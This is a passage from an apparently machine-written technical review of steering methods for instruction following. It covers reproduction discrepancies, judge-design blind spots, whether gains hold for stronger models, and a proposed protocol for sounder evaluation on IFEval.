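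Kang and Kim take this result as evidence that DIRECTER does no harm when the emphasised instruction is irrelevant. It also gives reason to doubt that the whole gain on IFEval comes from emphasising the right words. The sample has only about 108 prompts, so the largest gain, 4.9 points, is roughly five prompts. But steering random tokens also helped, and together the two results make it plausible that steering adds a point or two regardless of which words it emphasises.

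DIRECTER's gains don't come from writing shorter answers, which would give the model fewer chances to break a rule. Its answers averaged 388 tokens, compared with 387 without steering.

### Reproducing the vector results

Heyman and Vandeputte reran the original vector method with Stolfo and colleagues' code. Without the written instruction in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B scored 39.1%, compared with the published 30.1%. Mistral 7B scored 5.7 points higher than published, and the other two models came within 2 points of their published scores. With the instruction included, the rerun scores ranged from 1.2 points below the published ones to 3.1 points above.

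The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling cannot explain a difference of 9 points. Different software versions or small rounding differences between GPUs might, since one changed token early in an answer can change everything after it. The way the scores are averaged makes such changes look larger. Both sets of figures give every type of instruction equal weight, so with $K$ types, one answer in a type with $n$ prompts changes the score by

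$$\frac{100}{K n} \text{ points}$$

The 163 format prompts cover 13 types if all languages count as one type. One answer in a type with five prompts then moves the score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 points in an average that weights every prompt equally. If each of the 14 languages counts as its own type, there are 26 types, and the answer to a language's only prompt moves the score by 3.8 points. Two or three such answers would account for most of the gap in Gemma.

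A difference of a few points between two vector methods means little unless both ran in the same set-up. The large gains are still credible. Without the written instruction, S-PSR, the trained vector with a strength for each token, beat the rerun of the older method by 16 to 43 points, far more than the older method's two runs differed from each other.

Heyman and Vandeputte's main table also appears to contain a copying error. The row for constant vectors at every layer, combined with the written instruction, has the same eight numbers as a row from the smaller test, which leaves out the five types of instruction with arguments. The appendix gives lower accuracy for the full set, for example 82.3% instead of 87.0% in Gemma 2 2B. The rows for S-PSR and A-PSR don't have this problem.

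### What the checks and the judges miss

IFEval's programs check only the form of an answer, so they pass empty sections and repetitive lists in capitals. Any method that searches for the highest-scoring setting, or trains on answers that pass, can end up exploiting these gaps.

The papers therefore add a measure of quality, usually from another language model. Each measure has a blind spot of its own:

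- Stolfo and colleagues did not show their judge, GPT-4o, the instruction. This is the best design of the four for catching an answer that neglects the user's request, and it did catch the false list of American colonies.
- Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt for rating coherence reserves the top score for answers without hallucinations, but also tells the judge that a completely incorrect answer could still get it. A fluent but false list of colonies might therefore score well.
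- Kang and Kim showed GPT-4o mini the whole prompt and told it to ignore the formatting instructions. A judge may not fully manage that, and could give some credit for compliance that the benchmark has already counted.
- Venkateswaran and Contractor's reward model gives one overall score, which mixes the quality of the writing with compliance.

Heyman and Vandeputte also use the same judge to help choose the answers that PSR trains on and to score the results. They use the IFEval program in the same two ways for accuracy. PSR thus learns from answers that passed both checks, including any that passed for bad reasons. The resulting bias in the scores may be small, since the filter only removes answers with a coherence below half the maximum, but scoring the results with a different judge would have been safer.

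Human ratings are scarce. In Kang and Kim's study, completed tasks rose by 1.9 points when people rated the responses and by 6.9 points when GPT-4o mini did. People rated responses to only 50 of the prompts, but their figure is still the better guide to whether users would notice an improvement.

### Do the gains hold for stronger models?

The four papers cover a wide range of sizes but a narrow range of dates:

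| Experiments | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues; Heyman and Vandeputte | Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini (3.8B), Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | September 2023 to July 2024 |
| Venkateswaran and Contractor | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B and 72B), Granite 3.1 8B | December 2023 to December 2024 |
| Kang and Kim | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B and 14B) | July to September 2024 |

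The newest of these models is two years old. Newer models tend to follow more instructions unaided, so it matters whether steering helps less when the unsteered score is higher. The next table sorts the results for two methods by that score. For both methods, the prompt included the written instruction.

| Method | Model | Unsteered (%) | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
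| S-PSR | Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 23.7 | 62% |
| S-PSR | Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 16.4 | 49% |
| S-PSR | Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 17.3 | 63% |
| S-PSR | Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 7.4 | 52% |
| DIRECTER | Llama 3.2 1B | 61.3 | 0.3 | 1% |
| DIRECTER | Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.9 | 3.2 | 9% |
| DIRECTER | Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.4 | 2.0 | 7% |
| DIRECTER | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5 | 4.3 | 19% |
| DIRECTER | Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.6 | 1.9 | 10% |

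S-PSR's gain in points shrinks as the baseline rises, but the share of failures it removes shows no clear decline. DIRECTER shows no clear trend on either measure. SpotLight's results don't suggest that its benefit declines with model size. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's experiments, it removed 16% of the failures in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 12% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, compared with 8% to 19% in the smaller models.

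If these shares held for a model that already follows 95% of instructions, S-PSR would add about 2.5 to 3 points and DIRECTER about half a point. This is a long extrapolation from a few models of different families, and it assumes that a strong model's remaining failures are like a weak model's. They may well be harder to fix, because a strong model already avoids the careless mistakes that extra emphasis can correct.

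IFEval is a poor test of whether steering helps current models, because they already score so high that they have little room to improve. They still struggle with other kinds of instruction, such as the whole-document constraints on which Goldstein and colleagues tested GPT-5.5. Attention steering ought to reduce drift over a long text, but the evidence for this comes from five-turn conversations with older models, and Venkateswaran and Contractor acknowledge that the answers in their tests were not particularly long.

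IFBench, which tests less familiar kinds of instruction, would also leave room for improvement, but none of the four steering papers uses it.

Only the developers of the leading closed models could test steering on them, but anyone with enough hardware could test it on recent open-weight models.

In models that reason at length before answering, a vector added at every token affects the reasoning as well as the final answer, though the user's instruction usually applies only to the answer. A vector for lowercase would push the model to reason in lowercase, which is probably harmless, but one for JSON or brevity could interfere with the reasoning. Steering only the first few tokens, as Zhu and Zhu did, might avoid this, but they tested this only on the choice between boxed and plain-text answers.

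### What a sound comparison would include

In a convincing test, researchers would first run the unsteered model on the original IFEval prompts and continue only once its score matched what others report for that model. This check alone would have revealed the gap between 42% and 73.5%. They would also state the limit on answer length and publish every answer, so others could see which prompts changed and why.

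A fair test would include the written instruction in the prompt for every method, since people would use the methods that way. The prompt-only baseline would get as much tuning as the steering methods, including worked examples and repeated instructions. A placebo would be easy to add. For attention steering, it would be an irrelevant sentence, and for vector steering, a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. The method's own contribution is its gain over the placebo.

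The steering settings should be chosen using prompts that are not in the test set, and some of the test instructions should be of kinds not used in training or tuning. People who don't know which answers were steered should rate a sample of the answers for both correctness and fluency.

The test also needs more prompts than IFEval has. Let $\delta$ be the true gain and $d$ the share of prompts whose result changes in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, the number of prompts must be about

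$$n \approx \frac{7.84\, d}{\delta^2}$$

If steering fixes 5% of prompts and breaks 3%, then the net gain $\delta$ is 0.02, the share of prompts that change $d$ is 0.08, and the required number of prompts $n$ is about 1,570, nearly three times the size of IFEval. If the same share changed on IFBench, which has 300 prompts, a test could reliably detect only gains of about 4.6 points or more.
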